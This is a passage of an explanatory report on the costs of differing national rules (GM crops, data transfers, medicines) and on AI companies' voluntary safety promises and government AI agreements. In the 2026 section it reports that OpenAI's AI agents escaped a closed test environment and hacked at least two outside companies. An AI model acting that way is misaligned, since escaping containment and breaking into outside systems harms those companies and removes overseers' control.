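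Governments are already discussing a protocol that would add more crimes to the UN Cybercrime Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Chinese proposal to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI, and a broader Russian draft that again includes extremism. The EU wants evidence of a gap in existing law first, and Britain and Norway are also cautious. The UN will consider the protocol at a meeting in January 2027. The convention still needs 37 more ratifications to take effect.

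## What differing national rules have cost: GM crops, personal data and medicines

Governments never agreed on a common rule for genetically modified (GM) crops or for personal data, so exporters and websites have to follow different rules in different countries. These differences have lost exporters sales, and they burden small firms more than large ones. But the best-known estimates of the total cost, at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, are based on weak methods and mostly come from business-funded groups. Differing rules have also prevented harm, most clearly with medicines, where regulators share tests and inspections but still make their own decisions.

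### Why the United States and Europe parted over GM crops

In 1986 the US government decided that its existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests could also cover GM crops, because it wanted to regulate the finished product rather than the method used to make it. In 1990 the European Community chose to regulate by method and required approval for every GM organism. The difference mattered little until 1996, when American farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale. That year the British government, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"). This gave Europeans less reason to trust regulators. The first GM crops also offered shoppers little, since resistance to insects and weedkillers mainly helped farmers. Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, and from October 1998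 the EU stopped approving new GM products.

The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty adopted in 2000, made it easier for countries to refuse GM imports. An exporter needs the importing country's consent before the first shipment of live GM organisms meant for release into the environment, such as seed. Grain for food or feed has a lighter procedure, in which countries announce their approvals in a shared database and importing countries decide under their own laws. A government may refuse even when the evidence of harm is uncertain. The protocol has more than 170 members, including the EU and China, but the United States, Canada and Argentina never joined. They preferred the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), under which food-safety measures generally have to rest on a risk assessment.

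Those three exporters took the EU to the WTO in August 2003, according to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. In September 2006 a panel ruled that the EU had run an undeclared moratorium until 2003, which unduly delayed decisions on 24 products, according to the research institute IISD. It also found that six member states had banned EU-approved products without adequate risk assessments. The panel did not apply the Cartagena Protocol because the protocol did not bind the complaining countries. It also did not examine whether the EU may require approval before sale, because nobody had challenged that, according to the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*.

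The exporters won the case but gained little from it. The moratorium had reportedly cost American maize growers about $300 million a year in exports (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The EU did not appeal. It had already resumed approvals in 2004, but mostly for imports rather than planting. When the European Commission tried to make Austria drop its bans, ministers from the other member states voted this down. A 2015 law then let each member forbid planting for reasons other than safety, such as land use, and 17 of the 28 did so. The United States never imposed retaliatory tariffs in this dispute, and tariffs would not have made Europeans want GM food. Europe does import large amounts of GM soya, but for animal feed, which shoppers do not see.

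### Viptera, approved in America and refused in China

One of the costliest mismatches over GM crops was between the United States and China. Viptera is a type of maize that the Swiss company Syngenta engineered to kill caterpillars. US regulators approved it in 2010. Syngenta applied for Chinese approval the same year but began selling the seed to American farmers before China had decided. Grain stores mix maize from many farms, and pollen blows between fields, so Viptera spread through the American supply. In November 2013 China began rejecting shipments that contained it, including maize from farmers who had never bought the seed, as Syracuse Law Review's *Syngenta Settles U.S. Corn Litigation* explains. China approved Viptera in December 2014.

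Farmers who sued Syngenta said China had rejected 131 million bushels of maize, according to AgWeb's *Farmers Sue Syngenta Over Viptera*. That was less than 1% of the 2013 American harvest of nearly 14 billion bushels. The claimed losses were much larger than the value of the rejected maize because losing a big customer can lower the price of the whole crop. A fall of 20 cents a bushel, for example, would have cost growers about $2.8 billion. In early 2014, a grain trade association put the damage at $1 billion to $2.9 billion, according to a document in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. The farmers' experts later estimated it at about $5 billion.

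Syngenta answered that market forces had driven prices down and that exports to other countries had made up for the lost sales to China. The record 2013 harvest lent some support to its argument about prices. But a Kansas jury awarded nearly $218 million to about 7,300 growers in June 2017, Insurance Journal (2018) reports. Syngenta then settled with growers, grain handlers and ethanol plants across the country for $1.51 billion, according to Goeringer's *Syngenta Announces $1.51 Billion Dollar Settlement to MIR162 Class Action Suit*. It admitted no fault. Using an earlier figure of $1.4 billion, Aiken's *Q&A* estimated that the deal was worth about 14 cents a bushel, of which farmers would keep 5 to 7 cents after legal costs.

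None of these figures measures the loss to the United States as a whole. Cheaper maize hurt growers but helped the cattle farmers and ethanol makers who bought it, and a settlement partly reflects each side's fear of losing in court. The case probably changed behaviour more than the WTO ruling did. Syngenta had argued that China should not have a veto over what American farmers plant, according to MPR News' *Syngenta settles U.S. farmer lawsuits in China corn trade case* (2017). The $1.51 billion settlement gives seed companies a strong reason to hold back a new crop until the slowest big importer approves it, which gives China something close to that veto.

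### Three deals on sending personal data to America

Personal data cross the Atlantic every time a European uses an American website, and inspectors can't stop them at a port as they can a cargo of maize. Since 1995 EU law has protected nearly all personal data under general rules, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) tightened in 2018. The United States has separate federal laws for fields such as health, finance and education, but Congress has never passed a general privacy law. Around twenty states have passed their own, starting with California in 2018.

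EU law lets data flow freely only to countries whose protection is "adequate", so that companies cannot escape the rules by moving data abroad. The European Commission has declared American protection adequate three times, each time for companies that promise to follow a set of privacy principles.

| Deal | Years in force | What the EU's courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 2000 to 2015 | Struck down: US security agencies could override its principles, and Europeans had no way to go to court |
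| Privacy Shield | 2016 to 2020 | Struck down: surveillance went further than strictly necessary, and the official who handled complaints could not bind the agencies |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since 2023 | Upheld by the lower court in September 2025; appeal pending |

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, brought the cases that ended the first two deals. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) cites American surveillance as the reason both times. Companies that promised to handle data carefully still had no power to limit the intelligence agencies.

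For the third deal, President Biden ordered limits on surveillance and created a Data Protection Review Court, which is part of the Justice Department rather than the judiciary, to hear Europeans' complaints. The French politician Philippe Latombe challenged the deal in the lower EU court and lost. The court held that agencies may collect data in bulk without prior approval as long as a court can review the collection afterwards, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, still considered the deal politically fragile because it was vulnerable to changes in Washington.

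One such change came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court upheld in *Trump v. Slaughter* the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the companies' promises, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. Schrems's group, noyb, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the deal has therefore collapsed, because the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC 259 times.

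Officials on both sides disputed this at a conference in November 2026, saying that the FTC could still enforce the deal and that the ruling mainly concerned its commercial side, not government access to data (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). But the surveillance side has a similar problem, because President Trump also fired two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) discusses the resulting court case. Latombe's appeal was still pending in November, and Schrems's lawyers were drafting a new challenge.

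More than 3,700 organisations take part in the deal. If it ended, most could switch to standard contracts that the EU has approved, but those are also risky. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for using such contracts to send Europeans' data to the United States after Privacy Shield ended.

### A formula for the cost of overlapping rules

Much of the cost of a patchwork comes from doing nearly the same work several times. Suppose a firm operates in *n* places, and complying with the first one's rules costs *F*. For each further place, the firm has already done a share *s* of the work. Its total cost *C* is:

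*C* = *F* × [1 + (*n* − 1) × (1 − *s*)]

With 20 states and an overlap of 75%, the cost is *F* × (1 + 19 × 0.25), or 5.75 times the cost of meeting one set of rules. The table shows this calculation for two invented firms. The smaller has revenue of $10 million a year and would pay $50,000 to meet one set of rules. The larger has revenue of $10 billion a year and would pay $2 million.

| Overlap between 20 sets of rules | Multiple of *F* | Small firm (share of revenue) | Large firm (share of revenue) |
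|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $1,000,000 (10%) | $40 million (0.4%) |
| 75% | 5.75 | $287,500 (2.9%) | $11.5 million (0.12%) |
| 90% | 2.9 | $145,000 (1.5%) | $5.8 million (0.06%) |
| Complete | 1 | $50,000 (0.5%) | $2 million (0.02%) |

The large firm always pays 40 times as much as the small one, but it has 1,000 times the revenue. Raising the overlap from zero to 75% removes most of the cost. Regulators can therefore save firms a lot of money by agreeing on definitions and forms, even if their rules still differ in other ways.

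Lawmakers can also exempt small firms. California's 2018 law applied only to businesses that had revenue above $25 million, traded the data of more than 50,000 residents or earned most of their revenue from selling data. The small firm in the table might well have been exempt.

The formula has limits. If one state's law includes everything the others require, a firm can follow it everywhere and the overlap is complete, although a strict law also raises *F*. If two laws contradict each other, a firm cannot satisfy both however much it spends, just as Syngenta could not have paid to make Viptera legal in China in 2013. The formula also leaves out the effect on customers whom firms stop serving. A small firm that sold in only three of the 20 states would pay $75,000 at 75% overlap, but people in the other 17 would have less choice.

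### What the published estimates measure

*Patchwork Financial Regulation a $780 Billion Drag on the Economy* (2018) put the cost of differing financial rules at $780 billion a year. IFAC, the global organisation for accountants, worked on it with Business at OECD, a business group that advises the OECD but is separate from it. They surveyed 251 managers at banks, insurers and other financial firms in July and August 2017. Respondents put the cost at 5 to 10% of revenue on average, and the sponsors inferred the global total from these answers. At 5% of revenue, that total would imply industry revenue of $15.6 trillion.

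The managers estimated their own costs, and the question also covered the cost of unclear rules, which can exist within a single country. The survey does support the formula on one point. About a fifth of respondents from firms with revenue under $100 million called the costs very material, compared with 11 to 14% at larger firms, according to the Spanish translation of IFAC's full report, *Falta de armonización normativa* (2018).

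Economists have better data on the GDPR. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a global cloud-computing company. After the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data and processed 15% less than comparable American firms, as if data had become 20% more expensive. But data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.5%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Frey and Presidente's finding that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%. It describes the most robust finding as that small firms bore the cost, while large ones gained from the resulting market concentration.

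Findings from interviews are more mixed. In *It may be a pain in the backside but* (2021), one large company put data protection at 15% of its legal budget and another at less than 5%. Small firms had trouble identifying any extra cost, apart from items such as cookie notices. One manager called the GDPR "stifling" because it pushed aside more innovative projects, an effect that would not appear in a legal budget.

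However, these studies measure the cost of a strict rule, not the cost of differences between national rules. Within Europe, the GDPR reduced those differences by replacing each member state's separate law.

The most quoted figures on American state privacy laws come from *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, by ITIF, a Washington think tank. ITIF estimated that if all 50 states passed such laws, they would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. It wants one federal law to displace the state ones (preemption), and its *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft among its donors.

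For this estimate, ITIF counted the privacy restrictions in each state from 2003 to 2021 and compared them with profits in each industry. Each extra restriction was associated with 0.39% lower profits. ITIF counted California's 2018 law as ten restrictions, so it estimated that the law cost firms in the state 3.9% of their $1.19 trillion in profits, or $46 billion a year, plus $32 billion for firms elsewhere. The comparison adjusted for the size of each state's economy, the year and the industry, but not for other lasting differences between states. Other causes of lower profits in states with strict laws could therefore be mistaken for effects of the laws.

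In support of its result, ITIF cites a study for California's attorney general that put the cost of initial compliance with the same law at $55 billion. ITIF's $46 billion is a yearly cost, so neither figure confirms the other. The Buckeye Institute's *A Federalism Opportunity in A Congressional Failure* (2023), a brief from an Ohio think tank, notes that supporters of privacy laws expect costs to fall after the first years, and calls this optimistic.

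ITIF's total also doesn't show how much a single federal law would save, because firms would have to pay to comply with that law too. None of these estimates isolates the extra cost of having many rules instead of one or subtracts the rules' benefits. The burden on small firms is better established than any of the totals.

### When it helped that rules differed

The strongest evidence for keeping separate regulators is thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. Doctors in more than 40 countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and over 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug in the United States, kept asking for better safety data and never approved it. The United States had only a few cases, mostly from trial samples and pills bought abroad. It would have lost that protection if it had agreed to accept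 West Germany's decision automatically.

Separate national decisions also showed that caution can harm patients. In the 1970s researchers compared Britain with the United States and found that American patients had waited years longer for useful medicines, including some beta-blockers for heart disease. Nobody could have made either comparison if a single regulator had decided for the whole world.

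Differing rules let governments experiment, and others can copy what works. In 2003 California became the first American state to require companies to tell people when their data had been stolen. By 2018 every state had such a law. The requirements still differ from state to state, because the states copied the idea but not the wording, and Congress never replaced their laws with a single national law.

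People in different countries also want different things. IFAC and Business at OECD concede that rules can reasonably differ because of culture or local priorities. A common rule on planting GM crops would have overruled either American farmers or most European governments, and the EU's own members could not agree on one.

Strict rules can spread without a treaty, as Bradford's Brussels effect predicts, and several American states have modelled privacy bills on the GDPR. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) suggests that closer scrutiny of small firms might even lead firms to compete to offer better privacy. But a strict rule can spread whether or not it is a good one. According to UNCTAD, the United States told the WTO panel that Europe's moratorium had encouraged developing countries to restrict GM crops. In 2002 Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during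 a severe food shortage, partly because it feared for its exports to Europe.

### Whether firms move to places with lighter rules

A shipowner can switch to a flag of convenience with little more than paperwork. Most businesses find it harder to move, and moving does not help if the rules depend on where their customers are. A company that sells to people in Europe has to obey the GDPR even if it has no office there.

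Firms move the parts of their business that are easy to move. In 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook transferred its contracts with about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish subsidiary to its American company, which put those users outside the law without requiring any engineers to relocate. Firms move whole business units less often, but BASF, a German chemical company, moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology division to North Carolina in 2012 because so many Europeans rejected GM crops.

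Withdrawing a product is often simpler for a company than relocating. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without written consent, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such suit in 2021. According to ITIF, the facial recognition company Clearview AI left the state, and Nest does not offer facial recognition in its smart home devices there.

Makers of medical devices could find a lax regulator more easily. In the EU they could choose among dozens of private certifiers, and approval from any one of them let a maker sell across the whole European market. In 2012 British journalists posed as the makers of a dangerous hip implant and found certifiers willing to approve it. Certifiers competed for customers, so a strict one risked losing business to the others. The EU tightened its supervision of certifiers in a 2017 law, but the case shows a risk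 of mutual recognition, because one lax approver can expose patients to unsafe products in every country that has to accept its decisions.

### Shared drug tests and a single audit for devices

Drug regulators have cut duplicate work without giving up their own decisions. In 1990, regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) to agree on how companies should test medicines. Experts from the regulators and industry draft a guideline, and each regulator consults on it at home. The regulators then adopt the guideline, which remains soft law until each puts it into its own rules.

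One early dispute was over how long to test a new drug on dogs or other non-rodents before approving it for long-term use. American regulators usually wanted 12 months and Europeans six, so a company that had finished the shorter test for Europe might have to run the longer one for the United States. In 1998 they agreed on a guideline of nine months, although Europe still accepts six. Another guideline let Japan rely on foreign trials if a smaller local study showed that the results applied to Japanese patients.

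The ICH also created a common format for applications. Four of its five parts are the same everywhere, and the first contains each region's own forms. This raises the overlap in the formula, but not to 100%. Each agency still reads the evidence and decides for itself, so a reviewer could still refuse a drug that other countries had accepted, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide.

It is hard to say how much faster patients get medicines as a result, because the United States also began charging companies for reviews in 1992 and used the money to hire more reviewers. Critics object that drug companies helped write the guidelines from the start, while patients and poorer countries had little say. Membership has since widened to include others, such as China's regulator, which joined in 2017.

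Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share inspections of medical device factories through the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which began full operation in 2017. An approved private auditor visits the manufacturer every year and checks its quality system against an international standard, ISO 13485, and each country's additional requirements. All five regulators can use the report. If the additional requirements make up 10% of each country's audit, a company that sells in all five countries pays for the equivalent of 1.4 audits instead of five. Greenspon includes the program among the past arrangements that could inform rules for AI.

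The manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest that Europe's device certifiers had. To guard against this, the programme's regulators assess the auditors and can withdraw their approval. Auditors must also report the most serious failings to the regulators within days. Each regulator keeps the right to inspect a factory and refuse a device.

Canada made the programme compulsory in 2019 for all but the lowest-risk devices. Some small manufacturers that sold only in Canada complained that they now had to pay for a longer audit designed for five countries. The EU is only an observer, so manufacturers that sell there still need a European certificate, although European auditors may take the programme's audit reports into account.

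## AI companies' promises to regulate themselves

AI companies began writing rules for themselves in the late 2010s. At the time, they faced no audits that could shut them out of a market, as medical device makers do, and most of their rules still carry no penalty. Companies have generally kept promises that required little of them, such as describing what their models can do. But several of the largest have weakened earlier promises to stop work on a model if they could not make it safe.

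### From principles to commitments

The first rules were broad statements of values. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, Google promised not to design AI for weapons. The same year OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, published a charter. In it, the company promised that if a safety-minded rival came close to building AI that outperformed people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI would stop competing and help the rival, on terms to be worked out later.

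Johnson and Bowman (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance*, made a case for soft law, meaning flexible rules that governments, companies and others write together. They preferred it to treaties, which take years to negotiate and bind only states, not the companies that build AI. They also warned that the bodies that write such rules can lack transparency and accountability. Companies can also drop flexible rules easily. Google removed its promise on weapons in February 2025. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on AI risks, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the other companies that turned to military uses after banning them.

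In July 2023, seven companies made eight specific commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers by attacking them, share information about risks, and label AI-made images and sound. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

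Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum that July, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes technical reports on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Unlike INPO, the nuclear operators' body, the forum was not set up to inspect or grade its members.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining when a model would be too dangerous to develop or release. The deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), thirteen of the companies did not yet have a framework. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

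### How a safety framework works

A framework is a set of if-then rules. The company names a danger, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and decides how much risk it will accept. It then chooses a test result that would indicate too much risk and the safeguards a model with that result must have.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of biology novices can complete a key laboratory step on their own. A company might set its threshold at 30% of novices succeeding with a model's help. If a model reaches that threshold, the company must show that its filters block 99% of test requests for such help. If the filters block only 90%, the company holds the model back until they improve. Because a model's abilities can jump between tests, a cautious company would act at 25%.

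Anthropic applied such a rule in May 2025. Its tests could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would help novices make weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

Few frameworks are as specific as the invented example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision.

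### Which companies loosened their frameworks

In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would first check that doing so did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and would announce the change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if adequate safeguards were not ready. It now promises a delay only in narrower circumstances, which include being ahead of its competitors. Google DeepMind tightened part of its framework in September 2025 by adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

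Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Loosening a rule can be reasonable when the danger turns out to be smaller than people feared, as it did with gene splicing. But OpenAI's clause depends on what rivals do, and their actions are not evidence of whether its own model is dangerous. Each company can defend such a clause because holding back alone may achieve little, but if every company has one, the least careful company can set the standard for all. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar concern about frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors. They also note that companies often revise their frameworks without listing or justifying the changes, so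 outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or backing away from them.

### What the scorecards measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of compliance with the White House commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

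The average score was 53%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. On protecting model weights the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its individual scores fit only the lower figure.)

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Some companies on the list also build few models of their own, so parts of the commitments hardly applied to them. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-made images and sound, is inflated by companies that passed because they made no models that generate either.

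Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other companies 41%. This gap does not show that membership helped, because the members are mostly the large developers for whom the White House designed the commitments, and companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join. Such self-selection also complicated the studies of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code.

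The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the newest scorecard and covers nine companies. A panel of experts graded them from A+ to F in six areas, using 37 indicators. The best grade for sharing information was B+. The best grade for "existential safety", which concerns catastrophic loss of control, was D+, and six of the nine companies failed in that area.

| | What the graders examined | Highest | Other results | Lowest |
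|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that 16 companies kept the 2023 commitments | OpenAI, 83% | Average of 53% | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of 12 safety frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | Median of 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices at nine companies | Anthropic, C+ | OpenAI (second) and Google DeepMind (third), C | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, F |

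The three scales are not comparable, and the last depends on the judgement of reviewers chosen by a group with strong views on AI risk. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the index's grades do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use. Still, graders using different methods all found large differences between companies, and none gave any company full marks.

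### The calls for restraint in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists both among the events that led to wider calls for restraint.

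A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the number of signatories had passed 1,200 by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, a more limited request than an immediate slowdown. OpenAI supported the letter as a company, in a statement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

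In September, Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

The Trump administration preferred voluntary promises. In August it agreed on a framework with leading AI companies but kept the text private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies asked the administration to publish the framework, because the public could not otherwise oversee how the government reviewed frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

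On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
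4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord and called it only "a start". Basu also notes that *The New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, internal checks like those in the first two layers can fail when managers ignore the results.

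### Anthropic's delay and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of building a model. The delay was meant to improve the security of Anthropic's weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, much less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

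*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week pause "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause may shrink Anthropic's lead while hardly slowing the industry, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals have not stopped. The extra time could still make Anthropic's model safer.

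Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, combines the announcement with a proposal for a law on frontier AI. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Axios' *AI leaders beg* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes companies shaping regulation to suit themselves, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. The suspicion is reasonable, because fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms. Anthropic's shares also rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the plan to hurt the company much. But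 a rule can benefit a company and still be needed. DuPont stood to gain from limits on CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer. A better test is whether the rules would apply only to companies with the most capable models and whether Anthropic would find them costly too. Chesterman, however, describes it as common for technology companies to accept regulation in theory and oppose specific proposals.

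### Why rivals struggle to slow down together

A company that slows down alone can lose customers, staff and investors to those that don't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can also raise standards, in a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says this makes those companies more interested in the practice.

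This may work for practices that help with hiring, but the grades for safety frameworks suggest it has limits. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that copied the best practices among the twelve would have scored 54%, while the actual leader scored 34%. Most of the frameworks were then less than two years old, so companies may not have had time to copy one another.

The executives who backed the September call may each be willing to slow down if the others do. Their problem would then resemble the linked trade game, in which joining becomes worthwhile once enough others have joined. But they would still need to know that the others had slowed down, and a company can train a model without its rivals knowing.

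Antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to delay new models. The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict with competitors who agree to limit what they sell. If OpenAI and Google agreed to postpone their next models by six months, customers would wait longer for better products.

A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law when they agree on common rules. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. There is good reason for such strictness, because companies can also work together to delay improvements. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they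 had conspired to hold back devices that reduced smog. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

Under antitrust law, a company may still delay its own model, as Anthropic did. Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, and they can probably share safety research. The Defense Production Act allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements that give companies a defence against antitrust claims, but it is unclear whether this would cover a slowdown. An exemption would remove the legal risk, but companies would still be tempted to break their agreement.

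### How the promises compare with earlier self-regulation

Earlier self-regulation schemes lasted best when they involved few organisations, and few companies can build frontier models. Only six companies signed the September accord. But the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral did not sign, and both have failing grades on safety.

AI companies only partly share a reputation. OpenAI's incident in July increased pressure on the whole industry, much as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators. But unlike those operators, AI companies compete for customers. Anthropic promotes itself as the careful one, so it might gain business from a rival's failure.

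AI companies' self-regulation differs most from earlier cases in the penalty for breaking a promise. Gene-splicing researchers risked losing their grants, and nuclear operators risked a shutdown. California can fine an AI company up to $1 million for violating the company's own safety framework, but that is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Stelling and colleagues also note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

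Better audits would help outsiders learn whether companies keep their promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors deep, secure access to non-public information, which none of the three scorecards could rely on. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company. But outside checks did little to improve Responsible Care, where a bad result had few consequences. Under the September accord, auditors report failing controls to a committee of the company's own board, and no regulator gains the power to hold back the model.

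## Agreements between governments on AI

Agreements between governments have given no regulator the power to hold back a dangerous model, and neither has the White House accord of September 2026. Governments have signed many texts on AI since 2019, but most are not legally binding. The one general treaty on AI lets each country decide how to deal with private companies, and it exempts national security. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the strongest models, agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not said publicly what would count as an incident.

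### The OECD principles and the G7 code

In May 2019 the OECD's 36 members and six other countries adopted five principles for AI. Under these principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights, be open enough for people to understand and challenge its results, work safely, and have someone accountable for it. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

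The principles are so general that they rule out very little. The transparency principle is that companies should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", so a company can claim to follow it whether it publishes two pages about a model or two hundred.

The OECD's definition of an AI system has had a clearer effect. Since 2023 it has covered machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 and the Council of Europe's treaty use nearly the same words. Governments had little to lose by agreeing on a definition, which makes this a coordination problem like the telegraph's. A shared definition saves companies some work in finding out which laws apply to them, although the duties in those laws still differ.

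The G7, a group of rich democracies, began its "Hiroshima process" in May 2023 and that October published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that build the most advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, including testing models before and after release, reporting their limits, sharing information about incidents and protecting model weights. In February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire for companies to report what they had done, and about 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, published answers that April. The common format makes the answers easier to compare, but nobody audits them. American chemical companies also assessed their own progress in the first years of Responsible Care, with poor results for pollution.

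### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

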